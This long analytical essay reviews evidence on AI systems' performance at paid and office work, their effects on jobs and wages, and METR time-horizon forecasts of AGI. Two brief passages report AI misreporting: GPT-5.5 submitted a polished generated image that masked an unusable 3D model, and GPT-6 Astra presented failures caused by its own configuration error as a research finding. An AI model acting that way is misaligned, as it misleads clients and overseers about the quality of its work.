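Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. Its developers adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four earlier systems matched the human rate of about 3%. On two models it had not seen, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It ranked the models nearly correctly, but its pass rates for these two were more than double the human rates.

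Checking this kind of work seems to take the same skills as doing it. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, which it submitted. The 3D model was untextured and badly shaped, but a judge could discover this only by opening the model and inspecting it. AI agents are still poor at operating 3D modelling software, so a client who wants to know whether the design is good will have to inspect the model or pay someone else to do it.

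### Office work

AI systems do far better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work that people do mostly on computers. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation score a model by comparing its work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and saying which they prefer. They score a public subset of 220 tasks this way, and each comparison takes more than an hour.

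In the first results, the experts rated the best model's work (Claude Opus 4.1) as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines this score. GPT-5.4 later reached 83%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores because it sells some of these models, although a competitor's model came first in its original test. The experts may also have recognised some of the AI work. Grok, for instance, occasionally referred to itself by name.

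GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, and the kind of work is a more likely explanation for the difference than the length of the projects. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the Remote Labor Index includes a great deal of design, video and 3D modelling. Models did best on the shortest GDPval tasks, but success rates on the Remote Labor Index do not fall as the human working time rises. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided not to summarise the index's results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate.

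GDPval's instructions also differ from those in an actual job. Each task comes with all the necessary context, and the model gets one attempt and cannot ask questions. When OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work these out. Working out what the boss wants and which of several spreadsheets is current can be a large part of an employee's job.

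A GDPval score also doesn't measure the share of work that an employer could use. When experts reviewed tasks where GPT-5 had lost to the professional, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% of these losses as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic, which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23% of cases they preferred the AI's version, unlike the original grader. Taste clearly affects the grades, since experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

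Newer tests of office work also give mixed results. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, rated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 90 Elo points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on long knowledge-work assignments. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Astra's analysis was better than Sol's, but its presentation was worse. Astra also had the highest score, 69%, on a test of business workflows.

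### Automating one organisation's own tasks

The research organisation Epoch AI tested the models on tasks that its staff do regularly, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of their outputs if an employee had submitted it.

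Some of the faults would be easy to miss. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. In general, the models were better at well-defined work such as coding than at work that required judgment.

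Models that score 65% may be less than two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because the requirements they miss may be the hard ones. The chance of meeting every requirement is also much lower than the chance of meeting each one. If a report has to meet ten requirements and a model meets each of them independently 65% of the time, it would produce a fully acceptable report only about 1% of the time. At 90% per requirement, that would rise to 35%, and at 99% to 90%. Real requirements are not independent, but the calculation suggests that a model could improve for a long time while completing almost no tasks, then complete most of them after a little more improvement.

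Epoch's result also understates what the models can do, because its staff removed a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 could usually complete on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the remaining test will always make the models look incapable. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, had earlier tried to automate his own job and failed on every task, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

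### Why partial success saves little time

Checking can use up most of the time that AI saves. Suppose that a task takes a person 10 hours and that checking an AI system's attempt takes 1 hour. If the attempt is good enough, the person has spent 1 hour. If it isn't, the person does the task from scratch and has spent 11. When the AI succeeds with probability *p*, the average is

1 + 10 × (1 − *p*) hours,

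so the fraction of time saved is *p* − 0.1. The table shows what this means at different success rates, along with a case in which checking takes 2.7 hours. A minus sign means that trying AI first loses time.

| Success rate | Time saved if checking takes 1 hour | Time saved if checking takes 2.7 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | −7.5% | −24.5% |
| 10% | 0% | −17% |
| 16% | 6% | −11% |
| 60% | 50% | 33% |
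| 90% | 80% | 63% |
| 100% | 90% | 73% |

If checking the AI's work takes one hour, trying AI first loses time whenever its success rate is below 10%. The rise in success rate from 2.5% to about 16% on the Remote Labor Index would therefore turn a small loss into a small gain. In their 2030 scenarios, Korinek and colleagues assume that each use of AI cuts the cost of the work by about 36%. If human time were the only cost, a saving that large would require a success rate of 46% in this example.

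The longer checking time in the table comes from GDPval, where Patwardhan and colleagues used the same method. Their tasks took a professional 404 minutes on average, and reviewing an AI version took 109 minutes, or 27% as long. Without review, GPT-5 would have been 90 times faster than a person. With the review and the work that people had to redo included, it was only 1.12 times faster, a time saving of about 11%. GPT-4o, an older model with a success rate of 12.5%, made the work slower. At GPT-5.2's rate of 70.9%, the saving would be about 44% if every result that the experts rated as equal to or better than the professional's were good enough to use.

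This calculation is biased against AI in some ways. Supervisors also check human work, but Patwardhan and colleagues left that time out. They also assumed that people gain nothing from a failed attempt, though they can often repair it. If repairs in the 10-hour example took 5 hours on average instead of 10, a success rate of 16% would save 48% of the time, not 6%. This may be closer to how people use AI at work, and it would make Epoch's 65% considerably more useful than the repeated failures suggest. But repairs could also take longer, for example if a hidden mistake early in an analysis affected everything after it.

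People can also choose which tasks to give to AI. Someone who knew in advance which 16% of tasks it would complete could give it only those and save 14% of their total time. Learning to predict this is probably one of the main benefits of experience with these systems.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of errors that nobody catches. A reviewer who skims saves time on every task, but one missed error in a contract could cost more than that time was worth. As long as someone spends an hour checking each 10-hour task, even a perfect system saves no more than 90% of the labour. To save more, people would have to trust the system without checking its work, or trust another machine to check it.

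### Timed trials with programmers

Randomised trials avoid some of these assumptions because they measure how long people take to do tasks. The best-known trials come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In early 2025, it studied experienced software developers working on their own open-source projects and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Fortune reported that METR enlisted 16 developers, who expected AI to make them faster. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers still believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

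That result came from tools that are now well out of date, and METR started a larger trial in August 2025. It recruited 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more, and by 4% for the new ones, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

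METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Working time also became harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

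Leaving a few tasks out of a trial could greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has nine 2-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI reduces to 2 hours. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%. Over all ten tasks it would be about 50%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis by an outside writer, adjusts for missing tasks and developers and arrives at a speed-up of about 20%. It uses assumptions chosen to favour AI, so the 20% figure is not a best guess.

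However, counting every such task as time saved would exaggerate the benefit, because without AI the developer might never have spent 20 hours on the long task. Epoch AI makes this point in a study of the software behind OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Engineers without AI would have built less or something different, so the time they would have needed to produce the same code is an upper limit on the time AI saved them.

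Fair trials are therefore getting harder to run just as the tools seem to be getting more useful. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. In a survey from May, METR (2026) asked people separately how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they produced. It regards surveys as a flawed complement to other evidence because people have trouble answering such questions accurately. The developers who thought they were faster when they were slower are an example. Even an accurate figure for time per task would not show whether firms produce more or employees work fewer hours.

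### Work outside the tests

Neither the Remote Labor Index nor GDPval includes physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, which make up 34% of working hours, but mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed, while nursing and general repair are not. But robots are competitive with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, this share will take 40 years to reach 10%. AI could speed this up by making robots more capable or easier to build, but for now the gap between what machines can do and what they are worth using for is much larger for physical work than for office work.

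The tests also leave out most dealings with other people. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client, such as tutoring, and jobs that required working in a team, such as project management. They acknowledge that a system could therefore score 100% and still do worse than people at other remote work. Even in the fields they did cover, the briefs were finished after someone had worked out what the client wanted, so the tests omit that part of the work. A client who asks an architect for a larger bathroom, for example, may discover over several conversations that she needs a second one instead.

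None of these tests gives a system responsibility for something over months. A few tasks in GDPval would take an expert several weeks, but every task in these tests ends when the system hands over its files. Mazeika and colleagues left out search-engine optimisation, for example, because nobody can judge it until the search rankings have had time to change. An accountant may have to defend a tax return to an inspector two years after preparing it, and knowing this affects how she prepares it.

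## What has happened to jobs, wages and working hours

By 2026 enough firms had used AI for long enough that economists could look for its effects on output, working hours and employment in company records, payrolls and job advertisements. The most detailed evidence on output comes from software development, where AI tools spread early and every change to a program leaves a dated record.

### Output per worker

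In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests, batches of code changes that a developer submits for review before they become part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

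AI probably caused only part of this rise. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole company at once. Their preferred estimate is that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. About 12% came when a developer started using the tools, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods put the average gain since adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither figure is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time, but its true size is uncertain.

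Conditions at the company also favoured AI. It paid for unlimited use of the tools, and adoption raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, where there may have been no effect. On the other hand, developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, though nobody measured what the extra code accomplished.

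Extra reviewing offset some of the time saved on writing code. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by automating more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, although this measure would miss faults that take years to matter.

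*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the extra code through later stages on its way to customers. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. Many developers who appear not to use AI now use it privately, so the study matches each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. The table shows how much output rose for developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

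| Stage of production | Output relative to similar developers without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks because people still have to do something at each stage. Somebody has to review the changes, fit them together and decide that the program is ready for users. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more code is a very poor replacement for more reviewing. For example, suppose that the two initially count equally, that human effort stays the same and that the amount of code rises *x*-fold. Output at the next stage is then

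(½ × *x*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

times what it was. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption made for this example, but with any weights the ceiling is finite.

Customers are another bottleneck. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and has risen somewhat on Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, and a growing share of new apps have hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them.

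These figures leave out software that companies write for their own use, which is what many programmers produce. Each release may also contain more improvements than before, which a count of releases would miss. So the 30% figure could understate the gain in useful software, while the 17-fold rise in lines of code is a very poor measure of it. The human bottleneck may also not last, since machines had taken over much of the reviewing within a year at the company with the doubling target.

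### Working hours

At 1.46 times their earlier rate, the engineers at that company could in principle have finished a week's usual pull requests in a little under three and a half days and worked less. Instead, the number of days a month on which a developer recorded any activity rose from 14.1 to 15.2, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. According to calculations by He and colleagues, the extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output. The saved time therefore went mostly into producing more code, and developers perhaps also worked a little more.

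The measure of working time is rough. A developer who submits more pull requests will show activity on more days even if the working week stays the same, and an agent may finish a job while its user has dinner. Slack time would not appear in the records either. Still, the gain was unlikely to become leisure, because the company had asked for twice the output in the same week and salaried employees who finish early usually get more to do. A faster tool doesn't change who sets working hours, and the history of the factory week suggests that hours fall when workers or governments press for it.

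Joshua Mask (2026), an economist at Temple University, examined the pay, hours and employment of new workers across other occupations. He found no consistent negative effects in occupations exposed to AI. Large payroll studies are less useful here because they often count only full-time workers. A worker whose week was cut from five days to three might disappear from the data, which would look like a lost job.

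### Total employment and young workers

Economists have not found that AI has had a large effect on total employment. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale University wrote in an article for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. They found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable over the first 33 months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Clubic's *L'IA n'a pas détruit le marché du travail*, a French news report, adds that the mix changed in much the same way as when personal computers and then the internet spread through offices. A Budget Lab analysis dated 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

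Companies' explanations for layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. Clubic reports that American firms announced 1.2 million job cuts in 2025 and gave AI as a reason for about 55,000 of them. Some of those firms probably used AI as a respectable excuse, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has acknowledged. Other firms may have cut jobs because of AI without mentioning it, and layoff announcements don't count firms that simply stop hiring.

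A fall in hiring would affect beginners first, and the best-known evidence of an effect of AI on jobs concerns them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

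This gap also widens when young people enter other occupations instead, so it does not mean that one in five of these jobs has disappeared. Suppose that 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others. If 10 who would have entered the first group enter the second instead, the groups have 90 and 110 members, a gap of 18% without any loss of employment. Such shifts may account for part of the result, because total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample was only about 2% lower than in November 2022. But employment in every older age group had grown, so the young did lose ground.

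Several details point towards AI as a cause. The fall is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves. The fall comes from less hiring rather than more departures, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and programming jobs. Base pay has hardly changed, so employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners rather than paying them less.

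The same economists call their findings descriptive, do not claim to have measured what AI caused, and list good reasons for caution. Exposed and unexposed occupations already followed somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks once the economists account for how much education an occupation requires, though that requirement may be why AI affects the occupation, since language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. The gap is also larger in their sample than in national surveys.

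### The remote-work explanation

Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in the hiring of beginners. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, use records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, AI exposure and remote work each predict a fall in the hiring of beginners. But the occupations that AI can help with are largely the ones that people can do from home, so an estimate of either effect alone may include some of the other. When Lambert and Schindler estimate the two effects together, the effect of remote work remains, while that of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

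Remote work plausibly makes beginners less attractive to employers, because they are harder to train when nobody sits next to them. Fortune (2026) reports Federal Reserve research on the gap in unemployment between young and older workers. In jobs that require people to be present, such as nursing, the gap widened briefly in 2020 and then returned to normal, but it never returned to normal in jobs that people can do remotely. The researchers attribute up to 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic to remote work. In Mask's study, new workers in occupations suited to remote work also earned less than others.

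The dispute depends a good deal on timing. The newsletter article *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, in Forked Lightning, points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. AI chatbots can't have caused that part of the decline. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had only returned to roughly their relative position before the pandemic, and that they have since fallen below it. The gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The effect of remote work should level off unless remote work was still spreading, while the effect of a technology that keeps improving should grow. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' result also holds when they control for remote work.

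Estimating the two effects together may not settle the matter either. When two possible causes nearly always occur together, the estimate relies on the few occupations where they differ, and it tends to attribute more of the effect to the cause that is measured more accurately. Economists can measure remote work more accurately because employers state it in job advertisements, while exposure to AI is a guess about what a model could do in an occupation. The two causes may also reinforce each other. A manager who already sends a junior employee written instructions and gets a file back can send the same instructions to a machine. Remote work seems the better explanation for the first part of the decline, and AI a more likely one for the recent widening, but neither conclusion is secure.

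Unemployment figures show less of a problem than the payroll data. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined American survey data for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. Their unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. This was still true when the measure included people who said they wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. The paper did find some evidence of a link with remote work. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, had already noted in *Class of 2026* that unemployment had risen over the previous three years for young people both with and without degrees. That would be odd if AI were the main cause, since graduates are much more likely to do work exposed to AI.

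Both sets of figures could be right. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a shop is employed, so she doesn't raise the unemployment rate, but she is missing from a software firm's payroll. Her pay and prospects would be worse.

There is also evidence that firms that use AI heavily hire more beginners. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the financial company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs. The firms that spent most on AI increased their entry-level headcount by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. The economist Anders Humlum cites this as a reason to doubt that AI is destroying entry-level jobs. This counts against the simplest version of that claim, but AI need not have caused the hiring, because firms that are growing quickly tend to buy more of everything and hire more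 people. They might also be taking customers from competitors that are cutting jobs.

### AI agents and job advertisements

Most of these studies treat AI as one thing, although chatbots and agents may affect jobs quite differently. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) try to separate them in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*. They obtained anonymous records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. The records show whether a model ended its response by calling a software tool, for instance to run code or change a file, and the economists count such responses as agentic. By this measure, agents' share of the text that passed through OpenRouter rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later.

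The records do not identify employers, so Borri and colleagues infer each firm's exposure to agents from its share price. They measure how much each listed firm's shares tended to rise, over the most recent 26 weeks, in weeks when agent use grew unusually fast, after adjusting for movements in the whole stock market. They then compare this exposure with the number of jobs the firm later advertised. Their sample covers 1,784 companies and 34.8 million advertisements.

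Firms whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine. A second test uses the release of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, with each firm's exposure fixed at its level just before the release. Exposure had not predicted growth in advertisements in the months leading up to the release, but afterwards a firm one standard deviation more exposed had 4.73% lower growth over six months. Accounting for exposure to AI in general as well reduces the figure to 4.15%, or about 82 fewer advertisements out of 2,006 for an average firm in the sample.

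The fall was limited to less senior jobs, where growth was 4.54% lower. For senior jobs, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Advertised wages did not fall. The payroll evidence also suggests that the adjustment falls on beginners and does not come through pay. Because the two sets of data are so different, their agreement lends some support to both findings.

The weak point is the measure of exposure, which counts a firm as highly exposed if its shares rise when agent use grows. If investors expect agents to take a firm's customers, its shares should fall, and the firm will count as less exposed than one that agents do not affect at all. The measure is therefore closer to how much investors expect a firm to gain from agents than to how many of its employees agents could replace. Borri and colleagues check it against company reports and find that more exposed firms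 are more likely to mention AI agents in the following six months. This is modest support, because the difference is 1.39 percentage points on an average of 5.5%.

Share prices also respond to many other things, and with only 26 weekly observations per firm, much of the measured exposure must be chance. Chance alone would usually make a real effect look smaller, so a hidden common cause is the more serious worry. For example, firms whose shares rise when investors are enthusiastic about technology may have hired too many people in earlier years and slowed hiring in late 2025 for that reason. The flat trend before the release and the controls for industry, size and recent sales growth make this less likely but don't rule it out.

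Some of the detailed results are hard to explain. The estimated effect is largest in health, where coding agents are not an obvious replacement for people. The usual rankings of occupations by AI exposure, on which the payroll study relies, also do little to predict which firms cut their job advertisements. If agents were replacing junior office workers, one would expect firms that employ many such workers to cut their advertisements more than others.

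Even a correct estimate would only compare firms with one another. Nine months after the release, advertisements at the most exposed quarter of firms were about 1% below their earlier level, while those at the least exposed quarter were about 7% above it. Agents could have raised, lowered or had no effect on the total number of advertisements. An advertisement also shows only that a firm may hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI can lead employers to post more jobs they are less intent on filling, which would hide part of a real decline in hiring.

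### Why small effects leave the larger question open

The effects measured so far could stay modest or could be the early stage of a very large change. If AI did 0.5% of the economy's work in 2023 and its share doubled every year, it would do 4% in 2026 and 64% in 2030. If its share instead stopped growing at 4%, employment statistics up to 2026 would be the same.

Ordinary changes in the economy would make much of either path hard to detect. In the middle scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled for 2030, AI adds only 0.8 percentage points to unemployment. American unemployment rose by slightly more than that between April 2023 and March 2026, from 3.4% to 4.3%, and the Budget Lab does not attribute the rise to AI.

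Early data may also exaggerate the eventual job losses. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation, and uses American business records since 1978 to separate employment at existing firms from employment at firms that opened later. An employer can stop hiring within a month, but a new industry takes years to build. The studies of young workers and job advertisements are poorly suited to detecting this slower job creation. The main payroll sample follows firms that were present throughout the period from January 2021, and the study of agents fixed its list of employers at the end of 2024, so neither would count a job at a company founded in 2025.

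A long record of such recoveries is one reason many labour economists expect disruption without lasting mass unemployment. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Guy Berger (2026) expects sudden and often unpleasant changes in particular occupations, spread over years and probably decades. He expects overall unemployment to still depend mostly on recessions. He also complains that people who predict both very rapid growth and mass unemployment rarely explain what all the new output would be for.

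That expectation is reasonable for AI that does some of the work. In the payroll data, experienced workers kept their jobs and young people found more work in less exposed occupations. AGI could do the work of both groups, so even a perfect measurement of AI's effect on employment between 2022 and 2026 would describe an economy in which workers could move to jobs that AGI might also take.

Some changes would be more informative than the overall unemployment rate. If the employment gap spread to experienced workers, or to occupations where people now use AI mainly as a helper, the tasks left for people would be running out. If releases of finished software began to grow as fast as the amount of code written, machines would probably have taken over the reviewing and decision-making that now limit output.

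## How far away artificial general intelligence is

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". By 1985 they could do very little of it. Simon had helped to write a program that proved theorems in logic, and he may have thought that a machine capable of such difficult work would soon manage the tasks everybody finds easy. He and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997, and the one that did could only play chess.

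Unlike Simon, today's forecasters have measurements of past progress. But they still have to reason from the work machines can do to the work they can't. Some extend the trend in test results, some survey experts, some revise a forecast as news comes in, and some infer investors' expectations from interest rates. Their dates range from 2027 to after 2050, partly because they are not all forecasting the same thing.

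### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend that people cite most is METR's time horizon. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks. The agent succeeds less often as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and a larger *b* means a sharper decline. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore completes about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, though it doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours itself.

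The horizon at 80% reliability is much shorter than at 50%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies METR's data as of October 2026, lists 12 hours at 50% for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 70 minutes at 80%. GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier, had 5.9 hours and 66 minutes. The best horizon doubled in those two months at 50% reliability but grew by only 6% at 80%.

The estimates are also very noisy. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find the point where a model starts to fail, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less. METR had added longer ones in January, but people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest,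 so the lengths of the rest are estimates. By May, when Claude Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In its January revision, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. The old set of tasks had given 165 days for the same period, so changing the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time by about 20%. For models from 2024 onwards, the estimate was 89 days.

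On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), with far longer tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 16-hour horizon in the spring, doubling every four months, would have reached about the same length by Astra's release in September. The two figures agree only loosely, since 16 hours was a lower bound and the tasks have changed.

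### From a week of work to a month

For AI to complete tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours, its time horizon would have to grow 10.4-fold from 16 hours, which is 3.4 doublings. The table shows how long this would take from three starting points. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was 3.1 hours.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
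|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50%, spring 2026 | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 3.1 hours at 80%, spring 2026 | 5.8 | 23 months | 40 months |
| About 40 hours at 50%, September 2026 | 2.1 | 8 months | 14 months |

The dates run from the spring of 2027 to the summer of 2029. Measurement error makes them less certain than the table suggests. Metavert's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. That is a range of 3.5 doublings, which would take 14 months even at the faster pace.

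A month may also not be the right target, because the definition of AGI doesn't correspond to any particular horizon. If the target were a working year, the dates would be 14 months later at the faster pace and 25 months later at the slower one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that readers had wrongly taken METR's original study as confirmation that AGI was less than five years away.

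The calculation assumes that each doubling is as hard as the one before. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of the time humans need. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. I think this makes the trend in recent years more impressive.

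In Lee's figures, the best models took 21 months to get from 4 minutes to 40 minutes, mostly across the easy stretch, and then only 14 months to reach 12 hours. If Fithian is right, the chart understates how much progress has sped up since 2024.

Small changes in the pace of doubling also matter a great deal. If every doubling takes four months, there are ten doublings in 40 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% longer than the last, there are about seven. If each instead takes 10% less time than the last, the formula gives an infinite horizon at month 40, though something outside the formula would presumably prevent that. The first three doublings take 12, 13.2 and 10.8 months respectively, and METR's measurements are far too noisy to distinguish between these paths.

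### Benchmark tasks and real work

Most sceptics accept that the scores are rising but doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises METR for using completion times from a small, unrepresentative group of people. Witkin also lists differences between the tasks and real work that METR acknowledges: a program scores every task, the agent interacts with nobody else, resources are rarely limited, and a mistake seldom ruins the attempt. Developers can train models intensively on work that a program can score, so progress on such work may be faster than on other work. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, which estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months, raises the same possibility.

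METR's November update gives this objection some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks from the update that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Choosing what to test and recognising a good argument are a large part of research, and both are hard to score automatically.

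AI companies have also begun to publish how often AI agents succeed at their staff's work. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 13%. The rates range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

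In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from such data that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's horizon would have to double 9.3 times to grow from 16 minutes to a working month. That would take 37 months if it doubled every four months and 65 if it doubled every seven, so models would reach a one-month horizon between late 2029 and early 2032. Naam expects it to take even longer, because OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

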